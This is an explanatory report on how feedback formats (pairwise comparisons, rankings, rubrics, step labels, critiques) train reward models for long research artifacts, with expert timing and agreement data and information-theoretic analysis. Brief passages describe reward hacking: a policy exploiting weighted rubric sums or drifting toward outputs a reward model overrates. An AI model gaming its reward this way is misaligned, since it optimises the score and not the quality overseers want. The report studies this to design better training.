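# Which feedback formats give a reward model the most information per hour of expert time

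## Five ways an expert can give feedback, and how a reward model learns from each

A reward model learns from human judgments to score or compare the outputs of another AI system. Developers then use the reward model to train that system, so a limited number of human judgments can guide training on far more outputs than people could read. This method, called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), was developed on short texts such as chat answers and summaries, which a person can judge within a few minutes. But an expert may need an hour or more to judge a research artifact, such as a paper, a research plan or an experiment report with code, and few people have the expertise. It therefore matters what form of feedback the expert gives after reading.

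Suppose an expert has five hours to give feedback on four AI-written reports, A to D. All four address the same question from alignment research, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend. The question is whether a simple classifier can use a language model's internal activations to tell when the model is lying. Each report describes an experiment and draws a conclusion. The expert could give feedback in five formats.

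In a pairwise comparison, the expert says which of two reports is better, and the record contains the question, both texts and a mark on the winner. A ranking orders three or more outputs for the same task, and the record is the ordered list, such as B, D, A, C. With a rubric, the expert scores each report against a list of criteria, often weighted, such as "a control experiment rules out that the classifier detects the topic rather than the lie". Ten yes-or-no criteria applied to four reports produce forty entries. For step labels, the expert divides each report into steps, such as the hypothesis, the choice of data, the control and the statistics, and marks each one as correct, neutral or wrong. Four reports with twelve steps each produce forty-eight labels. A critique explains in writing what is right or wrong with a report and why, such as "C tests its classifier on prompts that also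 appear in the training data, so the high accuracy means little." The record is that text, attached to the report.

*Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) also covers corrections and demonstrations, in which the person fixes an output or produces one. But for a long report, those amount to redoing the research.

### Scalar and generative reward models

A scalar reward model assigns each output a single number, its score. In the usual design, described in Nathan Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), engineers add a small linear layer to a trained language model. This layer computes the score from the model's internal state at the last token of the text (a token is a word or a piece of one).

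A generative reward model writes an assessment before it gives its score or preference. *RLBFF* (2025) reports that generative reward models are about two orders of magnitude slower than scalar ones, in both training and use. They also depend more on the model they are trained from. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025) reports that training one from an ordinary instruction-following model failed, so it was necessary to start with a model that already reasoned before answering. The advantage of a generative reward model is that it can use an expert's written criticism directly, while a scalar reward model can use it only after someone has reduced it to a label.

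The system under training is known as the policy. In each round it writes outputs for a batch of prompts, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm shifts the policy's parameters so that high-scoring outputs become more likely. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, write the objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\,[\,r(x,y)\,]\;-\;\lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\Big]$$

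where x is the prompt, y the policy's output and r the reward model's score. The KL term measures how far the policy's output probabilities have moved from those of the starting model, and λ sets the price of moving. The penalty is there because a reward model is only a stand-in for the expert, and a policy that moves far enough will tend to find outputs that the reward model overrates. A cheaper use of a reward model skips training altogether: in best-of-N sampling, the policy writes N outputs and the user keeps the one with the highest score.

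This kind of training requires numerical scores, but a generative reward model that only outputs "B beats A" doesn't provide them. *RRC* (2026) derives scores by ranking outputs using a set of anchor responses.

### The training objective for each format

For pairwise comparisons the standard choice is the Bradley-Terry model, in which the chance that B beats A is a logistic function of the difference between their scores:

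$$P(B \succ A) = \sigma(r_B - r_A) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_B-r_A)}}$$

Training minimizes the negative logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the expert's choice, $-\log \sigma(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}})$. If the reward model scores B at 1.2 and A at 0.2, it gives B a 73% chance of winning. If the expert picks B, the loss is 0.31 and the parameters hardly move. If the expert picks A, the loss is 1.31 and training pushes the two scores towards each other. The loss depends only on the difference between the scores, so adding ten points to both changes nothing, and a comparison cannot teach the reward model that both reports were poor. It also treats slight and strong preferences alike, unless the expert records the strength of the preference. Lambert reports that Meta added a margin to the loss for that purpose in Llama 2, then dropped it for Llama 3 because the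 gains shrank at larger scale.

The Plackett-Luce model extends this to rankings. It treats an ordering as a series of choices in which the expert picks the best of all K outputs, then the best of the rest, and so on.

$$P(\text{ranking}) = \prod_{k=1}^{K-1} \frac{e^{r_{(k)}}}{\sum_{j=k}^{K} e^{r_{(j)}}}$$

Here $r_{(k)}$ is the score of the output in place k. If the reward model scores B, D, A and C at 2, 1, 0 and −1, the three choices have probabilities of 0.64, 0.67 and 0.73, and the expert's full ordering has a probability of 0.31. A reward model that scored all four reports equally would give that ordering a probability of 1/24, or about 0.04. With two outputs, the formula reduces to the Bradley-Terry model.

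Many developers instead split each ranking into pairs. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, the paper behind OpenAI's InstructGPT, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) showed labelers four to nine answers at a time to speed up collection, then turned each ranking into all its pairs, which gives 6 pairs for four answers and 36 for nine. When they shuffled the pairs into one dataset, the reward model overfitted after a single pass because pairs from the same ranking overlap heavily. They fixed this by keeping all the pairs from a prompt in a single training example. In *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023) proved that training on pairs and training on the full ranking likelihood both converge on the right scores when the true reward is linear in known features, and that the full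 ranking likelihood estimates them with less variance.

Rubric scores allow two approaches. If the expert's entries add up to a grade, the reward model can learn by regression, minimizing the squared gap between its score and the expert's. The alternative keeps the criteria apart. For each criterion i, a classifier learns to predict the yes-or-no entry $s_i$, and a formula combines the predictions using the weights $w_i$. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) gives the common version:

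$$R = \text{clip}_{[0,1]}\left(\frac{\sum_i w_i s_i}{\sum_{i:\,w_i>0} w_i}\right)$$

Negative weights mark faults to avoid. In *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026) built a reward model of this kind by training only a linear classifier on the internal state of an unmodified small language model, one criterion at a time. Their yes-or-no labels came from GPT-4o, not from people. As an alternative to the weighted sum, *Rubrics as Rewards* (2025) also tests giving the entire rubric to a judge model, which returns a single overall score.

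In a weighted sum, easy criteria can make up for a critical one, as *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* points out, and a policy in training can learn to exploit that. Suppose the missing-control criterion has a weight of 5, and error bars, earlier work, limitations and a clear summary have weights of 2 each. A report that lacks the control but does everything else scores 8/13, or 0.62. A report with only the control and error bars scores 0.54. Most researchers would prefer the second report, since the first one's result may be an artifact. Under the formula in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an output also earns credit for each fault it avoids. If the rubric adds a fault with a weight of −4 and the report without the control avoids it, that report's score rises from 0.62 to 0.71.

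Step labels turn the reward model into a classifier that runs once per step. With binary labels $y_i$ for K steps, and $p_i$ for the reward model's probability that step i is correct given the prompt and everything before it, the loss is

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{K}\big[\,y_i\log p_i + (1-y_i)\log(1-p_i)\,\big]$$

A reward model trained on step labels is called a process reward model. The labels have three classes when they include a neutral one. The model learns where a report goes wrong, which a verdict on the whole report doesn't show. But comparing two reports still requires a rule for combining the step scores. Suppose eleven steps of report C score 0.95 each and the step that picks the test data scores 0.10. The average is 0.88 and the minimum is 0.10. The minimum is the natural choice for a proof, but a research report can survive a bad step that nothing else depends on, and the labels alone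 don't show which steps those are.

Critiques do not fit any of these losses directly, because no formula turns a paragraph into a score. One workaround is to train a generative reward model to read the report and produce the expert's critique token by token, using the standard language-model loss. However, this loss penalizes every difference in wording, including differences that do not matter.

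*Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the human critique to check the reward model's own. The reward model writes a critique of two outputs and then picks a winner. A second language model extracts the core points of both critiques and measures their overlap with an F1 score, which balances precision (the share of the model's points that match the human's) against recall (the share of the human's points that the model found). The reward model receives −1 for a malformed answer, 0 for the wrong winner, 1 for the right winner, and 1 + λ for the right winner with an F1 score above 0.5. If the expert made three points about report C and the model made four, two of which match, precision is 0.50, recall is 0.67 and F1 is 0.57, so a model that also picked the right winner gets the bonus. The paper adds this check because a model can pick the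 right winner half the time by guessing, and training on the winner alone would also reward any poor reasoning that preceded a lucky guess.

### The cost of a judgment

The expert's time splits into two parts. Reading time is what the expert needs to understand an output before judging it, and judging time is the further time it takes to form and record a judgment in a given format:

*expert time = outputs read × reading time + judgments × judging time*

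*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (Wu, Ouyang and colleagues, 2021) reports that labelers needed about 2.5 minutes to read a passage and 1.5 minutes to compare two summaries of it. One comparison per passage would therefore have taken 4 minutes. The team asked for three comparisons per passage, which spread out the reading time and lowered the estimate to 2.3 minutes per comparison. The actual time was 1.8 minutes.

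The labelers saved that time because all the summaries shared one source passage, and each extra summary added little reading. With research artifacts, most of the reading is in the outputs themselves, so each additional report requires another full reading. The expert can reduce the reading time per judgment only by making more judgments about reports already read.

The table applies the account to the four reports. The judging times, which are the same in both columns, are assumptions chosen to show the arithmetic.

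| What the expert records about four outputs | Judging, in minutes | Total if reading takes 1 minute | Total if reading takes 60 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two separate pairwise comparisons | 2 × 2 = 4 | 8 | 244 |
| One ranking | 1 × 5 = 5 | 9 | 245 |
| Rubric, ten criteria each | 40 × 0.5 = 20 | 24 | 260 |
| Critiques | 4 × 10 = 40 | 44 | 280 |
| Step labels, twelve each | 48 × 1 = 48 | 52 | 288 |

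With one-minute outputs, step labels take six and a half times as long as comparisons, so an expert who sticks to comparisons can get through many more outputs. RLHF took shape under roughly these conditions. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) reports between ten seconds and five minutes for each annotated pair. With hour-long outputs, step labels take only 18% longer than comparisons. The expert has already spent four of the five hours reading before recording anything, and a quick format saves a few minutes at the end. The amount of information each format captures from that reading then matters more than how quick the format is.

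Reading two reports to make a single comparison also becomes wasteful. An expert who reads K reports on the same question can judge K(K−1)/2 pairs, so the reading time per pair falls from 120 minutes with two reports to 40 minutes with four. Ouyang and colleagues found that these pairs overlap, so a reward model learns less from six pairs drawn from four reports than from six pairs of new reports. But the four reports take four hours to read, while six new pairs would take twelve.

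This account is simplified, and it probably makes the elaborate formats look more efficient than they are. A rubric sends the expert back into the text to check things, and a report that takes an hour to read has more steps to label than a chat answer does. Ranking also takes longer, because an expert who has just finished report D read report A three hours earlier and may need to look at it again. In one respect the account overstates the time needed, since an expert can label steps while reading with little extra effort. Someone also has to write the rubric, which takes a fixed amount of time. That time is small per report if the rubric is used for hundreds of reports, but large if it is used for only four.

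### Four meanings of signal per hour

Dividing by hours is the easy part. The numerator, what the reward model learns, has at least four meanings in the literature.

The simplest measure of information is the number of bits recorded, which is the base-2 logarithm of the number of different answers the expert could have given. Two comparisons hold at most 2 bits, and a ranking of four holds 4.6. Forty yes-or-no rubric entries hold up to 40 bits, forty-eight three-way step labels hold up to 76, and a page of critique can hold far more. These are upper limits, and a criterion that 95% of reports satisfy yields less than 0.3 bits per entry. Bits also differ in value, since one about whether figures are legible is worth less than one about whether a control is missing.

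*JudgmentBench* (2026) applies a stricter test by checking whether expert feedback recovers a quality ordering that the researchers know in advance. For each of 30 tasks, its team prompted a model in different ways to generate outputs at three quality levels. Annotators scored the outputs with rubrics or compared them in pairs, so the team could check both kinds of feedback against the intended order. The test involves no reward model, so the way one is trained can't affect the result. The team acknowledges that quality differences created this way may not resemble those in real work.

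Researchers measure held-out accuracy by training the reward model on part of the judgments and counting how often it agrees with the rest, or with a benchmark of known answers. The last meaning is the quality of the policy trained against the reward model. This is what a developer is paying for, and it is the most expensive to measure.

These measures can disagree, sometimes badly. Counting bits favors demonstrations, which in Wu and colleagues' study were summaries written by labelers, because a demonstration potentially carries thousands of bits and a comparison less than one. Yet they found that a policy trained on 10,000 demonstrations plus 10,000 comparisons clearly beat one trained on 20,000 demonstrations, and the comparisons took about a third of the time to collect.

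Accuracy is a better guide, up to a point. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) scored 113 reward models on picking the right answer out of four and found that the scores had a correlation of 0.87 with results in best-of-N sampling. But when they trained policies against 17 of the reward models, those with benchmark scores anywhere from about 50 to 68 produced policies of similar quality. Some top scorers often helped little because they had been trained from a different model than the policy.

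Two theoretical results may explain this. Razin and colleagues proved, in a simplified setting, that a perfectly accurate reward model can train a policy more slowly than a much less accurate one, and their experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters fit the result. Accuracy depends only on order, so a reward model can rank our four reports correctly but score them close together relative to the spread of its scores for outputs the policy would hardly ever write. Training then barely moves the policy towards the better reports. Zhu and colleagues found that, in some cases, a policy that always picks the top-scoring output stays well short of the best, however many comparisons it learns from, even though the estimated scores converge on the true ones overall. This happens because scores are unreliable for outputs that the data hardly cover, and the policy picks those whose scores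 are too high.

For research artifacts, evaluating the policy also takes expert time. *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards* (2025) describes a model trained to write research plans. Expert comparisons of the plans were feasible in only one field, machine learning, and only for the final model. In all other evaluations, a jury of AI models graded the plans with rubrics, which is uncomfortably close to the signal the policy was trained on.

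## How long experts take to judge long research work, and how often they agree

The four-report example assumed that an expert takes an hour to read a report and half a minute to fill in a rubric entry. Records of experts at work suggest that an hour is somewhat low for a scientific paper and that half a minute is several times too short. They also show how often two experts reach different verdicts even when both take the time needed. This disagreement limits what a reward model can learn from either one.

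### Hours per judgment

The most useful record of pairwise comparison is *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), which tested AI models on tasks that take a professional seven hours on average, drawn from 44 occupations. For 220 of these tasks, experts in the same occupation compared unlabeled deliverables from AI models and a human professional. The expert read the request, up to 17 reference files and the deliverables, ranked the deliverables, and wrote a detailed justification. Each comparison took over an hour on average. Three experts judged each of three outputs per task, so testing one model took 1,980 comparisons, or about a year of full-time work for one person. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, machine learning experts took about 45 minutes to compare each pair of research plans.

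*Exposía* (Zyska, Rozovskaya and colleagues, 2026) describes how instructors in a university computer science course graded students' research proposals using a rubric of 36 criteria. Scoring one proposal typically took one to two hours. A full review, with scores, inline comments and a written assessment, took two to four hours early in the semester and one to two hours once the instructors had practice. The practiced full review took one to two hours, the same range as scoring alone, which suggests that written criticism adds little time once an expert has worked through a rubric, though the ranges are too wide to estimate how much.

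The proposals' three main sections averaged about 1,400 words in total, which most people can read in under ten minutes. Nearly all of the one to two hours therefore went to judging, including rereading parts of the text, which works out at one and a half to three minutes per criterion. At that pace, scoring four reports on ten criteria each would take 60 to 120 minutes instead of the 20 assumed earlier. The total would rise from 260 minutes to between 300 and 360, while two comparisons would take 244. A rubric may still be worth using, but it takes considerably more expert time even when reading takes an hour per report.

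Scientific peer review combines a score with a critique, and almost all the evidence on how long it takes is self-reported. *Scientific sinkhole*, a survey of 308 reviewers, found a median of four hours for a first review and two for reviewing the revised manuscript. *A billion-dollar donation* cites earlier surveys with a median of five hours and averages of 6 and 8.5, but found no objective measure of reviewing time. Conference reviews seem to be quicker. Reviewers for ISMIR, a conference on music information retrieval, reported an average of three hours. *Change the Funnel, Not Who May Submit* (Arbuzov, Mosbacker and Bei, 2026) assumes two hours for a proper review at NeurIPS, one of the largest machine learning conferences. Even at that rate, reviewing the 30,709 submissions to NeurIPS in 2026 took about 184,000 expert hours.

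None of these sources timed reading separately from judging. The two-hour re-review gives the closest estimate, because the reviewer already knows the manuscript. If judging alone takes those two hours, reading took the other two hours of the original four-hour review. This estimate is rough, since a re-reviewer also has to read the changes and usually has fewer faults left to describe.

Experts can also spend far longer on a review. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave AI agents the central questions of two unpublished NeurIPS submissions, then asked researchers who had written those submissions to review the agents' papers. One question concerned the structure and controllability of language models' personas, which is close to alignment research. Grading at this depth took days per review, and the team could study only two papers.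 The review time also excludes the months that the reviewers had already spent on the same questions. By contrast, Kirgis and colleagues point out that NeurIPS tells its reviewers to examine a paper's core arguments without verifying every line.

For *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026), 45 scientists judged whether each criticism in human and AI reviews of papers from Nature-family journals was correct, significant and supported by enough evidence. This took about three hours per paper.

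### How often experts agree

Patwardhan and colleagues report 71% agreement between two experts who judged the same output; coin flips would give 50%. They score a win for the AI deliverable as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0, and define agreement as one minus the difference between the two experts' scores, so a tie against a win counts as half agreement.

What 71% means for a reward model depends on why the experts disagreed. Suppose one deliverable in each pair really is better, and each expert independently picks it with probability p. Two experts then agree with probability

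$$p^2 + (1-p)^2$$

which equals 0.71 when p is 0.82. Under these assumptions, even a perfect reward model would match a single expert's verdict only 82% of the time, so that is the ceiling for held-out accuracy. The team's automated grader agreed with experts 66% of the time, which by the same reasoning means it was right in about 75% of cases. It did worse on outputs from capable OpenAI models, and it was itself an OpenAI model.

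NeurIPS has twice run an experiment on its own reviewing, in which two independent committees judged the same submissions. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports that in the 2021 round, the committees disagreed on whether to accept 203 of 882 papers, or 23%. Committees that accepted papers at random, at the same rate, would have disagreed on 35%. Each committee rejected about half of the papers that the other accepted. The committees agreed least on which papers were best. One picked 29 to highlight as talks or spotlights and the other picked 25, but only 3 papers were on both lists. This is a problem for reward models because training pushes a policy towards whatever scores highest.

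Each of those verdicts pooled several reviews and a chair's judgment, so single experts must agree less. In *Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, Cortes and Lawrence (2021) found a correlation of 0.55 between the committees' average scores for 166 papers in the 2014 round. Arbuzov and colleagues used that figure to estimate that the noise in one review has 2.45 times the variance of the quality that reviewers jointly perceive. That implies a correlation of 1/(1 + 2.45), or 0.29, between two single reviews. In their model, which assumes normally distributed quality and noise, two reviewers would put a random pair of papers in the same order about 59% of the time, and two panels of three would do so about 69% of the time. GDPval's experts agreed more often than the single reviewers, partly because the weaker models' work was easy to tell from a professional's.

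Rubric scores can look more consistent than they are. In the *Exposía* course, two instructors graded each of 55 draft proposals. Their agreement averaged 0.79 on a scale where 1 is perfect and large differences lower the score more than small ones. But scores on many criteria hardly varied, which raises the agreement expected by chance. Two graders who each ticked "yes" at random 95% of the time would agree on about 90% of entries. Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, averaged only 0.20. Uncorrected agreement was 0.62 for the criteria on methodology and reached 0.97 for those on form and structure. A rubric for research reports would presumably show the same pattern, with the least agreement on the items that matter most.

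The largest record of experts judging AI-written research comes from an automated system that produced 166 machine learning papers, 13 of them on AI safety and alignment. *FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports 282 reviews of 140 of them. Reviewers had access to the code, logs and raw results, and rated each paper from 0 to 10 in steps of 2. For papers with two or three reviews, the gap between the highest and lowest rating averaged 2.0 points, which the team considers in line with top conferences. However, no reviewer gave more than a 6, so large gaps were hardly possible. Ratings drawn at random from the overall distribution would have produced an average gap of 2.35 points.

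The table puts these records on a common scale. The last column shows how far the judges got from chance towards perfect agreement.

| Judgment | Who is compared | Observed | Expected by chance | Progress from chance to perfect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI or human deliverable better | Single experts | 71% agreement | At least 50% | At most 42% |
| Accept or reject, NeurIPS 2021 | Committees | 77% agreement | 65% | 35% |
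| Accept or reject, NeurIPS 2014 | Committees | 74% agreement | 62.5% | 31% |
| Student proposals, 36 criteria | Single instructors | 0.79 weighted agreement | Varies by criterion | 20% |
| Rating of AI-written papers | Single reviewers | 2.0-point gap | 2.35-point gap | 15% |

The quality of the work varied more in some rows than in others. Most of the AI-written papers were weak, and experts find it hard to agree on how to rank papers that are about equally poor. A reward model for research faces the same problem whenever one policy writes all the outputs. *Towards End-to-End Automation of AI Research* (2026) reports that an automated reviewer agreed with human assessments about as well as the human reviewers in the 2021 NeurIPS experiment agreed with each other, which is a low standard, judging by the figures in the table.

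### What disagreement can mean, and what to do about it

Some disagreements between experts are over borderline cases. Beygelzimer and colleagues showed the chairs of disputed papers what the other committee had written and asked for their view. In 48% of the responses, the chair called the paper borderline and saw no real conflict. Chairs had also marked in advance which decisions could easily go up or down a step. When the team counted disagreements within that range as agreement, the disagreement rate fell from 23% to 16%. It helps to let experts record that a call was close, because paying a third expert for another hour or more to break a near tie would give the reward model very little information.

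Some of the disputed cases involved error, where one committee had missed a serious problem that the other found, such as an incorrect proof, a methodological flaw or close prior work. The usual remedy for error is more judges. If each expert is right 82% of the time and their mistakes are independent, a majority of three is right 91% of the time, but this takes three times the hours. Voting also works badly for faults that most experts overlook. Suppose each expert has a 40% chance of noticing that report C tested its classifier on training data. A majority of three will notice it only 35% of the time, while at least one of them will 78% of the time. It is better to have the experts write down the faults they find, so that the others can check them. In *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers*, scientists agreed 86% of the time on whether a criticism was correct, which suggests that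 such checks can settle many disputes about facts.

They agreed only 60% of the time on whether a criticism was significant, and here the cause may be different values. One expert may forgive a thin experiment because the idea is new, while another wouldn't. More discussion doesn't necessarily help. After seeing the other side, the chairs stood by their own committee's decision in 45% of their responses and switched in only 7%. Cortes and Lawrence attribute about half of the variation in the 2014 scores to subjective opinion. More votes would estimate the average taste more precisely, but that may not be the taste the developer wants, or even one that any expert holds. The developer has to decide how to weigh novelty against reliability, and can either tell the experts the weights in advance or collect separate scores for each and choose the weights later.

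Graders can also differ in strictness, which is a milder version of this problem. The *Exposía* instructors who graded during the semester were told to give students the benefit of the doubt because the students' grades were at stake. Those who graded again afterwards had no such instruction, and on one criterion about the proposal's motivation, scored from 0 to 2, they gave scores 0.31 points lower on average. Joint practice sessions can reduce such differences. A pairwise comparison avoids them if the expert is equally strict with both reports.

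When experts differ in expertise, the developer needs to choose judges more carefully. *ReviewScore* (2025) had annotators judge whether points made in peer reviews were misinformed, and the groups whose research was closer to the papers tended to agree more. If one expert knows the subfield and two don't, a majority vote can override the best-informed judgment. Giving the specialist extra weight is better, but the developer has to identify the specialist, and self-rated confidence may be a poor guide. Tang and colleagues found that reviewers' average confidence was 4.3 out of 5 when they gave the lowest rating and 3.5 when they gave the highest rating any of them used, so confidence partly reflects how bad the paper is.

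A verdict alone doesn't show which of these causes is at work. In one *Exposía* example, two instructors gave a proposal 1 and 0 out of 2 for its research question. Both had written that the proposal lacked a clearly stated question, but they differed on how much to deduct. Kirgis and colleagues found something similar when they compared the authors' reviews with AI reviews of the same papers. The AI agents raised many of the same objections but gave the damning ones similar weight to minor complaints. In these cases, the experts mainly contributed a judgment of how much each fault mattered, which neither a single score nor an unweighted list of faults records.

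### Why the hours do not rank the formats

Dividing agreement by hours can't show which format is best, because the records differ in other ways too. In GDPval, experienced professionals compared bulky files, while instructors used the *Exposía* rubric to grade short student texts. Peer reviewers are usually volunteers, and they know that their verdict affects someone's career. Any of these differences could matter more than the format. Most of the records also combine formats. GDPval's experts justified their choices in writing, so nobody knows how long the comparison alone would have taken, and a peer review includes both a rating and a critique.

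The closest thing to a natural experiment comes from ALMA, a radio observatory that replaced review panels with a system in which each applicant team supplies someone to rank ten other proposals. Arbuzov and colleagues describe the results for more than 8,000 proposals. The typical spread in a proposal's rank was 2.63 places under the new system, compared with 2.59 in a simulation built from panelists' independent scores and 2.40 after the panels discussed the proposals. So applicants' rankings were about as consistent as panelists' independent scores, and panelists agreed somewhat more after discussion. But ALMA also changed the judges and began hiding applicants' names when it changed the format. To isolate the effect of the format, researchers would have to give the same outputs to comparable experts and randomly assign each expert to rank, compare or score them.

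## What statistical theory says about the information in comparisons, rankings and scores

Such experiments are expensive, so it helps to first work out how much information each format can provide in principle. A pairwise comparison provides at most 1 bit. A full ranking of K outputs provides at most log₂(K!) bits, which is 2.6 for three outputs, 4.6 for four and 12.3 for seven. An expert who makes mistakes provides less than these maximums.

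### Bits in a verdict that may be wrong

Suppose either of two reports is equally likely to be the better one, and the expert picks the better one with probability p. The verdict then carries

$$1-H(p), \qquad H(p) = -p\log_2 p-(1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits about which report is better, where H(p) is the uncertainty that remains after the verdict. An expert who is always right gives 1 bit, and one who flips a coin gives none. GDPval's experts agreed 71% of the time, which implies that p is about 0.82 if their errors are independent and equally likely on every pair. The remaining uncertainty is then 0.67 bits, so the verdict carries 0.33 bits, a third of the ceiling.

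Even this figure is probably too high, because experts make more mistakes on close pairs. In the extreme case, where experts are always right on some pairs and guess on the others, 71% agreement means they are right 71% of the time. If quality and noise both follow normal distributions, the same agreement implies that an expert is right 79% of the time and that each verdict carries 0.25 bits. For single conference reviewers, whose estimated agreement is 59%, the normal model gives 68% accuracy and 0.10 bits per verdict. Mistakes that experts share, such as favoring polished writing, raise agreement without adding information.

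The formula also shows how much information repeat judgments add. If p is 0.82 and errors are independent, three experts who judge the same pair provide a total of 0.66 bits, compared with 0.99 bits if each judges a different pair. A developer who needs to settle one particular dispute should pay for repeat judgments, but for training a reward model, expert hours yield more information when spent on new pairs.

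### Information about how much better one output is

A reward model also has to learn how far apart two outputs are. Fisher information measures how precisely data can estimate an unknown quantity. With enough data, the variance of the best estimate is about one divided by the Fisher information. Under the Bradley-Terry model, one comparison has Fisher information p(1−p) about the score difference, where p is now the chance that the first output wins. This peaks at 0.25 for an evenly matched pair and falls to 0.0475 when one output wins 95% of the time. Estimating the difference with a standard error of 0.5 therefore takes 16 comparisons for the evenly matched pair and 84 when one output wins 95% of the time.

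Close pairs therefore give the most information about score differences, as long as the expert hesitates because the reports are close. A tired expert who guesses will also split the verdicts evenly, but those verdicts give no information. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Shah, Balakrishnan and colleagues, 2015) accounts for this with a noise parameter σ that divides the score difference. The Fisher information becomes p(1−p)/σ², so for a close pair, doubling σ quadruples the number of comparisons needed for the same precision.

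Wang, Liu and Jin (2023) proved in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?* that if the better output always wins a comparison, it can be impossible to identify the best policy. For example, one policy might reliably write decent reports while another writes either excellent or terrible ones. Choosing between them depends on how much better "excellent" is than "decent", and an error-free ordering doesn't reveal that. *Beyond Pairwise Feedback* (2026) cites a result by Xu and Kankanhalli that a small change to a near-certain preference can cause disproportionate changes in the predictions for other pairs under both the Bradley-Terry and Plackett-Luce models, though Plackett-Luce is less sensitive.

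Experts can supply some of the missing information by recording how strong their preference is. Developers can use that strength to add a margin to the loss, as Meta did for Llama 2, or turn answers such as "slightly better" into labels between 0 and 1, as *Reward Models in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes. When two outputs are close in quality and the noise is normally distributed, the direction of a preference contains 2/π, or 64%, of the Fisher information in its exact size. Recording the size could therefore increase the information by up to 57%, and it takes only a few seconds after two hours of reading. This assumes the expert can state the size without adding noise, and a scale with a few levels would capture only part of the gain.

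### Rankings when reading is slow

Suppose an expert needs 60 minutes to read each output and 5 minutes for each comparison. One pair takes 125 minutes and yields at most 1 bit, or 0.48 bits an hour. Ranking four outputs can take five comparisons, since four yes-or-no answers can distinguish only 16 of the 24 possible orders. The ranking then takes 265 minutes and yields at most 4.6 bits, or 1.04 bits an hour, which is more than twice the rate for pairs.

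The table shows the same calculation for other reading times, assuming the expert sorts efficiently and so needs at most 3 comparisons for three outputs, 5 for four and 13 for seven.

| Reading time per output | Separate pairs | Rankings of three | Rankings of four | Rankings of seven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 minutes | 0.48 bits an hour | 0.80 | 1.04 | 1.52 |
| 10 minutes | 2.4 | 3.4 | 4.2 | 5.5 |
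| 1 minute | 8.6 | 8.6 | 9.5 | 10.2 |
| None | 12.0 | 10.3 | 11.0 | 11.4 |

Ranking can beat separate pairs only because the expert reuses what they have already read. Each comparison of a new pair can yield a full bit, while sorting four outputs takes five comparisons to yield 4.6 bits. When each output takes a minute to read, ranking four yields only 11% more information per hour than separate pairs, and when reading takes less than about 24 seconds, pairs do better.

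Mistakes lower the rates for both pairs and rankings. If each comparison carries 0.33 bits, pairs of hour-long reports yield 0.16 bits an hour and rankings of four yield at most 0.37. The figure for rankings is an upper limit because errors within a ranking are related. An expert who misreads report C, for example, is likely to misplace it against all three others. Rankings of seven look best in the table, but they take eight hours. Shah and colleagues cite a recommendation from psychology that people be asked to compare no more than seven options, and seven long reports are presumably harder to keep in mind than seven short items.

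Fisher information gives a similar answer. Take K outputs of equal quality, and ask how much one judgment reveals about the score of each output when the other scores are known. From the Plackett-Luce formula, the answers are

$$\text{best of } K:\ \frac{1}{K}\Big(1-\frac{1}{K}\Big), \qquad \text{full ranking}:\ 1-\frac{1}{K}\Big(1+\frac12+\dots+\frac1K\Big)$$

For a pair, naming the best output and ranking both give the same information, 0.25 per output. With four outputs, naming only the best gives 0.19 per output, while a full ranking gives 0.48. Since the expert reads each output once, these are also the amounts per reading. Ranking four outputs therefore gives nearly twice as much information per reading as comparing a pair, while naming the best of four gives less than comparing a pair. No ranking can reach 1 per output, so even a very long one gives less than four times as much information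 per reading as a pair.

### What the theorems on rankings prove

Saha and Gopalan (2018), in *Active Ranking with Subset-wise Preferences*, proved general versions of these results. In their setting, a learner repeatedly chooses k of n outputs and asks for a judgment, which follows the Plackett-Luce model. It has to produce a ranking of all n in which no pair is in the wrong order unless their quality parameters differ by less than ε, and it must succeed with probability at least 1−δ. If each answer names only the best of the k outputs, the number of queries needed grows in proportion to

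$$\frac{n}{\epsilon^2}\ln\frac{n}{\delta}$$

whatever the value of k. Larger sets don't help in the worst case, because the answer holds at most log₂ k bits and a good output wins less often against more competitors. If each answer lists the top m in order, the number of queries falls by a factor of m. Saha and Gopalan also showed that no algorithm can improve on these growth rates if it treats outputs the same regardless of how they are labeled.

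The theorem gives the number of queries, but the time each query takes depends on how much the expert has to read. Suppose a different expert answers each query. Full rankings of k outputs need about k times fewer queries than pairs, but each ranking takes k readings, so total reading time grows at the same rate as for pairs. Ranking can only reduce that time by a constant factor. This fits the Fisher calculation, which gives a gain of about two for four outputs and less than four for any number. Naming the best of k takes k/2 times as much reading as comparing a pair, without a compensating drop in the number of queries.

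These results also shouldn't be used to decide how many judgments to buy. With sets of four and ε at 0.1, one of the algorithms for winner-only answers would query each set more than 200,000 times.

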